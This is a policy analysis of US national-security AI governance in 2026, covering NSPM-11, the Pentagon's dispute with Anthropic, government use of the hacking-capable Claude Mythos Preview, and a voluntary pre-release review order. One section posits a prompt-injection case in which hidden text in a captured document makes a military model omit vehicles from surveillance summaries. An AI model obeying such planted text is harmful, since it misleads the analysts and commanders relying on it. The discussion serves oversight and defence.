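Agencies may not develop or use AI to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This adds little restraint, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance and the executive branch itself grants most of the authorisations, although *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) counts it among the new restraints in the administration's policy. Klare's reading is stronger on testing, where the memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" before agencies rely on a system.

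*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, raises a different objection to the accountability clause. The clause refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover non-citizens living in the country. EPIC's point applies to the clause's general sentence on privacy, since the surveillance ban that precedes it isn't limited to citizens. A memorandum can't take away constitutional rights, but an analyst who follows the text literally might take less care with a permanent resident's records.

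Companies can also benefit from the memorandum. It requires the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their most advanced technology. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting, data centre protection, and security research that companies cannot do alone. The memorandum specifically mentions the danger of malicious distillation, in which an attacker trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers and so copies much of its ability.

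A company can be willing in this sense without selling to the Pentagon, and the memorandum doesn't make the help conditional on accepting all lawful uses. Because threat-intelligence sharing is also a ground for a waiver, an agency could keep exchanging warnings with a developer after ending its other contracts. Crowell & Moring was more wary of another clause, which creates a reserve of private-sector AI specialists to help the government when needed. The firm asked whether taking part might become an unspoken condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

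### A flaw in a model in military use

Suppose a developer learns that text hidden in a captured document can make its model leave certain vehicles out of its summary of surveillance reports. In this invented example, the developer has a filter that stops the attack but also blocks 2% of legitimate requests.

Under an ordinary commercial contract, the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and reserves the right to change the service. It could turn on the filter for every customer that evening and explain the change on Monday. If it thought the flaw was serious enough, it could withdraw the model until it had a better fix. A customer who disliked the extra refusals could complain or leave, and might be owed a refund. Civilian agencies that buy under GSA's new clause have a little more protection, because the supplier must report certain material changes within seven days after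 making them.

Under NSPM-11, a developer must get the agency's approval before adding a filter to address a flaw in a deployed model. It would describe the flaw to the agency and send the filter with its test results. If the model runs on the Pentagon's own systems, the developer has to ask anyway because it cannot access the copy in use. If the developer hosts the model in a secure cloud, it may be able to turn on the filter by itself, and agencies are supposed to remove or forbid that ability.

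The approval rule makes sense because a commander in the middle of an operation might prefer a model with a known flaw, which analysts can work around, to one that suddenly refuses one request in fifty. Only the agency knows what those requests are for. But the memorandum sets no time limit for a decision and makes no exception for emergencies, so an enemy that discovered the flaw could exploit it for as long as officials deliberated.

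During the wait, the agency could still warn its analysts, stop feeding captured documents to the model, or switch the model off, since the clause bars only companies and adversaries from switching it off.

A developer that turned on the filter without approval would breach its contract if the contract contained the clause. Without the clause, the memorandum alone would give the government no claim against the company, because a presidential memorandum binds officials rather than companies. The agency could still terminate the contract for convenience. A single urgent fix would hardly amount to a repeated pattern of conduct, though several might.

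The example also depends on the meaning of "materially", which the memorandum doesn't define. A filter that blocks 2% of requests is probably a material change and one that blocks one request in a million probably isn't, but most updates lie somewhere between. The two sides could settle this in the contract by listing the changes that need approval, letting officials approve some kinds of security fix in advance, and requiring urgent decisions within hours. If the government rejected a fix, the developer could decline to supply later versions, though the agency might still be able to use the old one, depending on its licence.

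### The September and October deadlines

Trump gave agencies 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others. The deadlines, counted from 5 June, fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026.

| Deadline | Task | Who had to do it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Pentagon | No instruction |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national-security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB | No instruction |
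| 3 September | Issue an annex on sensitive matters | Not specified | Classified |
| 3 September | Plan access to computing power, including a test range for AI | White House science assistant; OMB | No instruction |
| 3 October | Change purchasing to bring in models from several vendors | Pentagon; intelligence agencies | No instruction |
| 3 October | Form security partnerships with companies | Pentagon; Energy Department; Director of National Intelligence; NSA | No instruction |
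| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risk | Pentagon; Director of National Intelligence; NSA | After White House review |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon, through the NSA; Director of National Intelligence | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies could have met most of these deadlines without the public learning of it. The revised weapons directive should be the easiest to check, because the Pentagon published the current version. No new version seems to have come out by early December 2026, three months after it was due. That is fairly good evidence of a delay but not proof, because the Pentagon has kept a related document private. It approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the public learned of the changes only when Bloomberg reporters read the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting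 Military Targets*.

A Pentagon memo of 20 October gave buyers contract templates for enforcing Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. These are not the clauses Tillipman was waiting for, because they implement a December 2025 OMB memorandum that doesn't apply to national-security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

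### Rewriting the directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

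The directive requires autonomous weapons to pass tests and reviews, but it is often mistaken for a ban. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Officials can waive some of the requirements, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, provides for notification of those waivers. A developer that accepts the directive as its only protection has agreed to less than Anthropic wanted, because a weapon that kills without a human decision could pass every review.

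NSPM-11 orders an updated directive that will ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and a review each year. Senator Ruben Gallego's office warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The office described the update's purpose as eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That phrase comes from the memorandum's general policy on adopting AI, but the concern is reasonable because the new directive must be consistent with that policy.

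Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes, such as accounting for language models, which were new when officials wrote the 2023 version. He doubted that the Pentagon could do a sweeping overhaul properly in that time. Horowitz pointed out that the Pentagon had planned an update before Trump ordered one, and that updating made sense because the technology was changing so fast. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline because the rewrite is large, or because disagreement or other work delayed a small one.

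The hardest drafting problem is deciding what counts as a weapon. On 24 July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions but keeping their basic structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

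This question is urgent for frontier models because they are more likely to do the work that precedes a strike than to steer a missile. Suppose a model reads thousands of reports and lists 50 targets, and an officer approves them in ten minutes, or 12 seconds each. The system would probably fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a human made every decision, but the officer could have checked very little of the model's reasoning.

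To close this gap, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Other provisions would turn parts of the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. The bill requires human judgment but, NOTUS notes, does not explain what that judgment should look like, so 12 seconds of an officer's attention might satisfy it.

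The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons have moved faster than its rules. The April targeting doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official described current practice and the doctrine describes possible future systems. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

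On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes and should be operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders aim to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. They write in their memo that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not grant the powers they want.

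It is uncertain how much Congress can hold back. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and that legislation may be needed mainly for the special budget and purchasing powers. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and senators could then ask about the missing directive.

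### Who decides what is lawful

Defenders of the memorandum can repeat the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic that soldiers cannot be subject to a supplier's veto and that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight. They can add that the military can't fit its usage policy to each supplier's beliefs, since one company might refuse to help with surveillance, another with nuclear planning and a third with a particular war.

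This argument is convincing about who controls a system already in use, but much weaker as a case for unlimited permission. A limit written into the contract before deployment doesn't surprise anyone in battle, and a commander can plan to use another product for the excluded work. The memorandum's preference for several suppliers makes that easier. Horowitz also asks how the country benefits if the Pentagon deprives itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

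Defenders can answer that written limits still have to be interpreted. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance but permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, which often contains Americans' messages, so someone has to decide when that analysis becomes mass surveillance. If the company decides, it still has a form of veto, while leaving the decision to the Pentagon means the limit protects the public only to the extent that the Pentagon interprets it honestly.

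The word "lawful" raises the same difficulty. The memorandum gives the government control of deployed systems, but Nguyen finds that it doesn't settle whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are permitted. In practice this favours the executive, because its lawyers decide first, often in secret, and people who don't know that an agency has analysed their records can't challenge it in court.

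The administration replies that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how they use AI. Horowitz, who served under Biden, agrees with this principle but doubts whether officials will apply it. He also finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses, required extra scrutiny of high-impact ones and set minimum risk-management practices. EPIC objects that Trump rescinded the memorandum without putting a comparable framework in NSPM-11. The governance policy due on 3 September could fill that gap if it contains rules that outsiders can check.

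A Government Accountability Office survey offers some evidence on how well the Pentagon supervises its own AI projects. It covered officials on 10 of more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were at an early stage. But the department does not require projects to follow the principles, which come from a nonbinding 2021 memo.

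The staffing figures cover the whole department and are more worrying. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that in February the division for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that put the division's parent office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who pressed Anthropic in negotiations to drop its limits, therefore also oversees the staff responsible for the department's own limits.

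Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to act. Nguyen wants lawmakers to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the new weapons rules and the accountability measures into law, and to fund independent testing. This would answer the complaints about unelected company executives and about an executive branch that judges itself. The main objection is that Congress legislates slowly while models change every few months. A statute could allow for that by setting the few limits that should not change and leaving test methods to an annual review.

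Congress would also need to know how agencies use the models, which has become harder to find out. On 20 November, Trump ordered all federal contractors to tell the White House and their agency "immediately" when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, and the order also applies to subcontractors. If a committee asked a developer how the Pentagon had used its model, the officials whose conduct was in question could decide which of the company's messages the committee saw.

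## Government use of Claude Mythos during the dispute

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. That became harder to argue after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a model that found and exploited software flaws better than its predecessors. Within two weeks, officials were negotiating for access to it while government lawyers defended the company's exclusion in court.

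### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

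Developers have fixed these flaws, so outsiders can check them. For many other flaws, Anthropic at first published only a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the flaw's details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. Until then, outsiders have to take the company's word for the total.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an independent test using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps,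 only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so its advantage came mainly from the attempts it completed.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

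Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, that would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. This isn't obviously cheaper than paying an expert for 20 hours, but an attacker can run many copies at once and doesn't have to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release the model to the public because attackers would have received it on the same day as the people who have to fix the flaws. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably block attacks without blocking defensive work. It created Project Glasswing to give the model to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find weaknesses in their own systems first. About 50 organisations had access at the start and shared up to $100 million of free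 use.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Confirming that each flaw was real, reporting it and distributing a patch now took the partners more time and effort than finding it.

Some people thought Anthropic exaggerated the model's risks. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that an administration official accused the company of using "fear tactics". Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe at launch is weak evidence that such models are harmless, because victims may not discover a break-in for months. The similar benchmark results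 are a better argument, since they suggest that Anthropic's lead was short.

The White House objected to Anthropic's plan in late April to add about 70 companies to Glasswing, which would have brought the total to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many customers without slowing down the government's use. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". On 2 June it announced about 150 new organisations, twice as many as the White House had reportedly opposed, and said it had worked with the government on the expansion. Either the talks had satisfied the officials or their objection was never as firm as the reports suggested.

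On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme, with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

### Which agencies had access

The agencies did not all get the model at once, and some that wanted it were still waiting two months after the announcement.

| Body | Access to Mythos Preview | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | In use by 19 April | Testing networks; later, reportedly, offensive work | Anonymous sources and a senator's public remark |
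| CAISI | Reportedly testing it by 21 April | Evaluation | Press reports |
| Other intelligence agencies | Some had it by June | Not disclosed | Press reports |
| Treasury | Negotiating in April | Protecting the financial system | Anonymous sources |
| CISA | None on 21 April | Would help defend civilian systems and infrastructure | Two anonymous sources |
| Other civilian agencies | Many waiting or blocked in June | Scanning their own networks | Five anonymous sources |

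CAISI presumably received the model under its testing agreement with Anthropic. Civilian agencies had no similar way to get it, and when they asked in April whether they could use Mythos, the Office of Management and Budget told them by email that it was looking into it.

Several agencies were still frustrated in June, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). One source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Another said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. Anthropic briefed the agencies' technology chiefs on Mythos in early May because nobody in the White House had done so.

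Agencies without Mythos lost less than the headlines implied, because they would still have had to validate every flaw the model reported and decide how to respond. Some had too few security staff to do this quickly. Several instead asked private companies for earlier warnings and faster patches, which they would have needed even with Mythos.

### What the NSA did with it

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was telling a court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, the NSA did not respond, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

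The best confirmation that the government was using Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In June he said publicly, citing the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, that Mythos had gotten into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that a US official had told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos to test the security of internal networks, under authority obtained through Project Glasswing.

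Warner and the official disagreed about what Mythos had achieved, but both said the NSA used it, so the agency probably did use it to look for weaknesses in its own networks. How many networks the model broke into, and how quickly, is much less certain, because the only figures come from a remark that the official disputed.

Reports of offensive use are less well supported. In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customised the model. According to TechRepublic's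 *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first tested its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses.

Offensive work would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because its policy for the Pentagon had allowed such operations even before the dispute. The NSA collects communications, and using Mythos for that could violate the company's restriction on mass surveillance, but none of these reports says the agency did so.

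### Amodei's meetings at the White House

On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent had an interest because hackers with a similar model could attack banks. Axios reported that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government.

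The White House called the discussion an "introductory meeting" that was "productive and constructive". It said the two sides had discussed opportunities to work together and "shared approaches and protocols to address the challenges associated with scaling this technology". Anthropic also called the discussion productive and listed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety as shared priorities. Neither side announced an agreement or explained what the protocols would contain.

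When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). The following week he said Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to Analytics Insight's *White House Drafts Path Around Anthropic AI Risk Flag for Agencies*.

Axios reported that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation and adopt Mythos. The guidance looked like the meeting's first practical result, but the agencies that complained in June still had no clear instructions. The discussion of protocols may have influenced the voluntary testing in June's Executive Order 14409, though neither side has publicly said so.

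Relations then worsened before Trump and Amodei met. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's newest models. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI, and on 14 September Trump attacked him on Truth Social, accusing him of posing as an angel. Lutnick said the same month that Anthropic was now on the right side, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic y Trump mantuvieron su primer encuentro* (2026).

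Amodei dined with Trump at the White House on 27 September, their first known in-person meeting. Trump had invited him personally after Amodei missed a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, because of a scheduling conflict. Amodei's critics circulated a document in the White House about his ties to Democrats, and months earlier some advisers had warned against a meeting because they thought the president would find him too odd, according to Exame's *Trump convida Dario Amodei, CEO da Anthropic, para jantar na Casa Branca* (2026).

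Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, treated the dinner as a sign that relations were improving. The public statements give little support for a more specific conclusion. A White House official said only that America would lead the world in superintelligence while protecting consumers. By the next day, neither side had said whether the dinner had changed their differences over regulation, exports or military use.

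The government's later actions are more informative. A month later GSA and Anthropic agreed on a discount for Claude, which would have been awkward if the president had still wanted agencies to avoid the company. However, GSA had been negotiating similar discounts with other developers, so the agreement may have had nothing to do with the dinner. On 18 November government lawyers opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, so any improvement in relations had not extended to the Pentagon's case.

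### How the Pentagon could exclude a company whose model it used

Agencies outside the Pentagon, including the Treasury, could legally negotiate with Anthropic while the designation remained in force. Judge Lin's March injunction had blocked Trump's order to every agency, and the designation covered only Pentagon procurement.

That does not explain the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, since the Pentagon oversees the NSA. One possible explanation is that the designation restricts what the Pentagon buys, and Glasswing gave participants free credits. If the NSA paid nothing, its lawyers could have argued that it was not procuring anything. No official appears to have made this argument publicly. The six-month period for phasing out Claude is a less convincing explanation, because it was meant for removing products already in use, and Mythos Preview was new.

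The waiver provision of NSPM-11, which Breaking Defense connected with Mythos, gave the NSA a firmer legal basis from 5 June, but it can't have authorised what the agency was doing in April.

Officials also had a practical reason to make an exception, because for a short time no other model was as good as Mythos Preview. During the earlier contract negotiations, a defence official had told Axios that the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good". Mythos Preview strengthened that argument, but competitors were soon catching up. In May the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had managed in April.

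A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck. The new version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence that Mythos Preview still had a lead. The NSA could therefore have found a fairly good substitute by May, but not an equal one. The lack of a substitute explains the rush for access in April better than it explains continued use in the summer.

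### A coherent policy or a divided government

Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, made the best public argument that the policy was consistent. He called Mythos a "national security moment" but said the Pentagon would not use Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk. He also said the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*. By this reasoning, the government can study Mythos without treating Anthropic as a trusted supplier, just as it can study a Chinese model without trusting its maker as one.

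His position also fits the Pentagon's original complaint about a supplier controlling a system during an operation. A red team that loses its model can resume the test later, but a commander who loses one during a battle may lose soldiers. A government could sensibly accept the risk of losing a model in testing but not in battle, and the waiver in NSPM-11 made that distinction a written rule.

The argument holds for evaluation and for tests of the NSA's own networks. It fails if the reports of offensive work are right, because the NSA would then be preparing to rely on Anthropic in operations against foreign states. An agency that considered Anthropic a "hostile party", as Michael called it in his March memorandum, would be very unlikely to invite the company's engineers in to set up the model. The NSA might answer that it could supervise them and control what the model reached, but such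 close supervision sounds like a less intrusive measure, and the designation required a finding that none was reasonably available.

Officials provided much of the evidence that the government was divided. "There's progress with the White House. There's not progress with [the Department of] War," one told Axios in April. Another complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and said it was succeeding. In May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that the administration had to disown an official's comparison of safety reviews to an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines). These mostly anonymous remarks come from people with a side in the dispute, so they are better evidence of bad feeling than of policy.

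Which agencies got access is stronger evidence that the government was not just trying to keep Anthropic away from combat while using Mythos for defence. A government with that aim would have started with CISA and the civilian agencies, which have no dispute with the company over weapons. The NSA had the model in April and CISA did not, even though Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. Axios suggested that CISA may simply have been slow because it had lost more than a third of its workforce, but that wouldn't explain why other agencies' technology chiefs were still blocked in June.

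The order of events also suggests that the government was divided. The NSA used Mythos first, the White House then drafted guidance, and the waiver came last. Agencies often adopt new technology in this order, and the resulting policy can still be reasonable. But in April the government had published no rule explaining why the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, could use a product that Pentagon contractors had to remove.

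The confusion continued after Trump signed the memorandum. Two weeks later, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, the successor model, because of the Commerce Department's export restrictions. One person told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions, but the official who had corrected Warner said its red teams had lost access to Mythos altogether. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for fear that the company might take its technology away from people who depended on it, but it was the Commerce Department that did so in June.

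## The voluntary pre-release framework under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order invites developers to give the government their most capable hacking models before other users get them. It also directs agencies to prepare the country's computer systems for attackers who have such models. Officials finished the rules for early access by August but had not published them by mid-October, so outsiders know them only from the order's text and from what people familiar with the briefings told reporters.

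### From a Pentagon testing plan to a 30-day review

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the dangers of models like Mythos Preview, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing requiring the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments deploy. That plan would not have restricted what developers released to other users.

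The final order concerns the release of models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made pre-release review mandatory. By May, the draft made it voluntary. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

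The abandoned draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on LessWrong, approved of the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle, so a model could be out of date by the time its developer released it.

The only other notable difference BGR found is that the May draft had officials consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the commerce secretary through the director. The change looks like a formality because the secretary, Howard Lutnick, already oversaw NIST, though he later played a leading part in that summer's disputes over particular models.

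Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost on substance, because Trump ended up signing practically the same document. Cooksey is right that the main provisions survived, including a government-set threshold and a government role in choosing who gets a model early. But two months is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months, so the delay itself was a meaningful gain for Sacks's side.

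### What section 3 asks of developers and officials

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for scoring models on advanced cyber tasks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. If the tasks were public, a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker would learn what the NSA finds hard to defend against. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that secrecy means developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. Companies also can't comment on the criteria, as they usually can when an agency sets a standard.

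The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray thinks choosing an intelligence agency over a civilian body may deter foreign developers, whose governments might not want them to give unreleased models to US intelligence. The designation identifies the models to which the rest of the section applies, but does not by itself impose any duty on the developer.

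A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for at most 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Under this wording, the 30 days end when the next partners get the model, which may be weeks or months before the public does. Many summaries, including NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, instead say that the 30 days run before public release. The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which the order left officials to work out with developers.

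The order doesn't specify what officials must do with their 30 days. It doesn't require them to run particular tests, write a report or give the developer a verdict, and it gives them no power to extend the period.

The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order has no criteria for selecting them. The order also has no rule for what happens if the government and the developer disagree about including a company.

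Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit before a company develops or releases a model. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause covers only "this section", and section 5 of the White House text leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export-control law against Anthropic's models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, without relying on section 3.

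### How the dates would run for an imaginary model

Suppose a developer finishes a model at the end of 2026, suspects it is covered, and takes part in every step. The dates are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether the model is covered | None |
| 15 January | The NSA director decides that it is | None |
| 20 January | The government gets access | Up to 30 days before release to other partners |
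| 19 February | Twenty-five banks and electricity companies get access | None |
| 2 April | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

The government has exclusive access to the model for 30 days, which is the only period the order limits. The banks and electricity companies then have access for six weeks before the public does. Public release therefore comes 72 days after the government receives the model and 88 days after the developer's first enquiry.

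If those 30 days ran before public release, as the summaries suggest, the government would first see the model on 3 March, 12 days after the banks. Officials would therefore have had little basis for helping to choose the partners. Under the draft that Trump rejected in May, the government could have kept the model to itself until 20 April. If partners then had the same six weeks, the public would have waited until 1 June.

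Now suppose that on 10 February government testers find that the model can break into a type of controller used in many water plants. They can tell the developer, ask it to wait, and warn CISA. The order doesn't let them make it wait, so the developer may still give the model to its partners on 19 February. It could also have skipped the process and released the model on 4 January. To block either release, officials would need legal authority from outside the order.

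### Hospitals, banks and utilities

Attackers will eventually get models as capable as those the order covers, whatever American developers do. Section 2 is about preparing for that. Most of its deadlines fell on 2 July, 30 days after Trump signed the order.

The order told CISA to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies have to follow, to speed up the defence of their systems, and to expand federal programmes that provide AI-based defensive tools. Outside the federal government, where its directives don't apply, CISA was to "facilitate access" to security tools and services for state and local authorities and for critical infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, those tools may include covered frontier models.

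The order does not guarantee that every rural hospital will get a model like Mythos. The Congressional Research Service observed that it relies on money Congress has already appropriated, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for more services to states and local authorities.

Small operators may find acting on a model's findings harder than paying for the model. A hospital with two IT staff, for example, might use a new model and get a list of 300 possible weaknesses. Someone would have to find out which are real, ask the makers of the hospital's scanners and record systems for patches, and decide when it is safe to switch a machine off to install them. If access to the model is restricted, the hospital would also have to protect its login from theft. Most small operators would probably benefit more from a service that does this work for them than from access to the model.

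In November, Congress was still discussing whether CISA had the capacity for this work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, urged the administration on 17 November to make sure local officials had up-to-date defensive tools. On 12 November, Senate appropriators had proposed more money and protection for CISA's staffing. CISA had lost so many staff that it would have struggled to reach thousands of small hospitals and utilities even with a clear plan.

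### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The public record on the clearinghouse is clearer. The order directed the Treasury to form it with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

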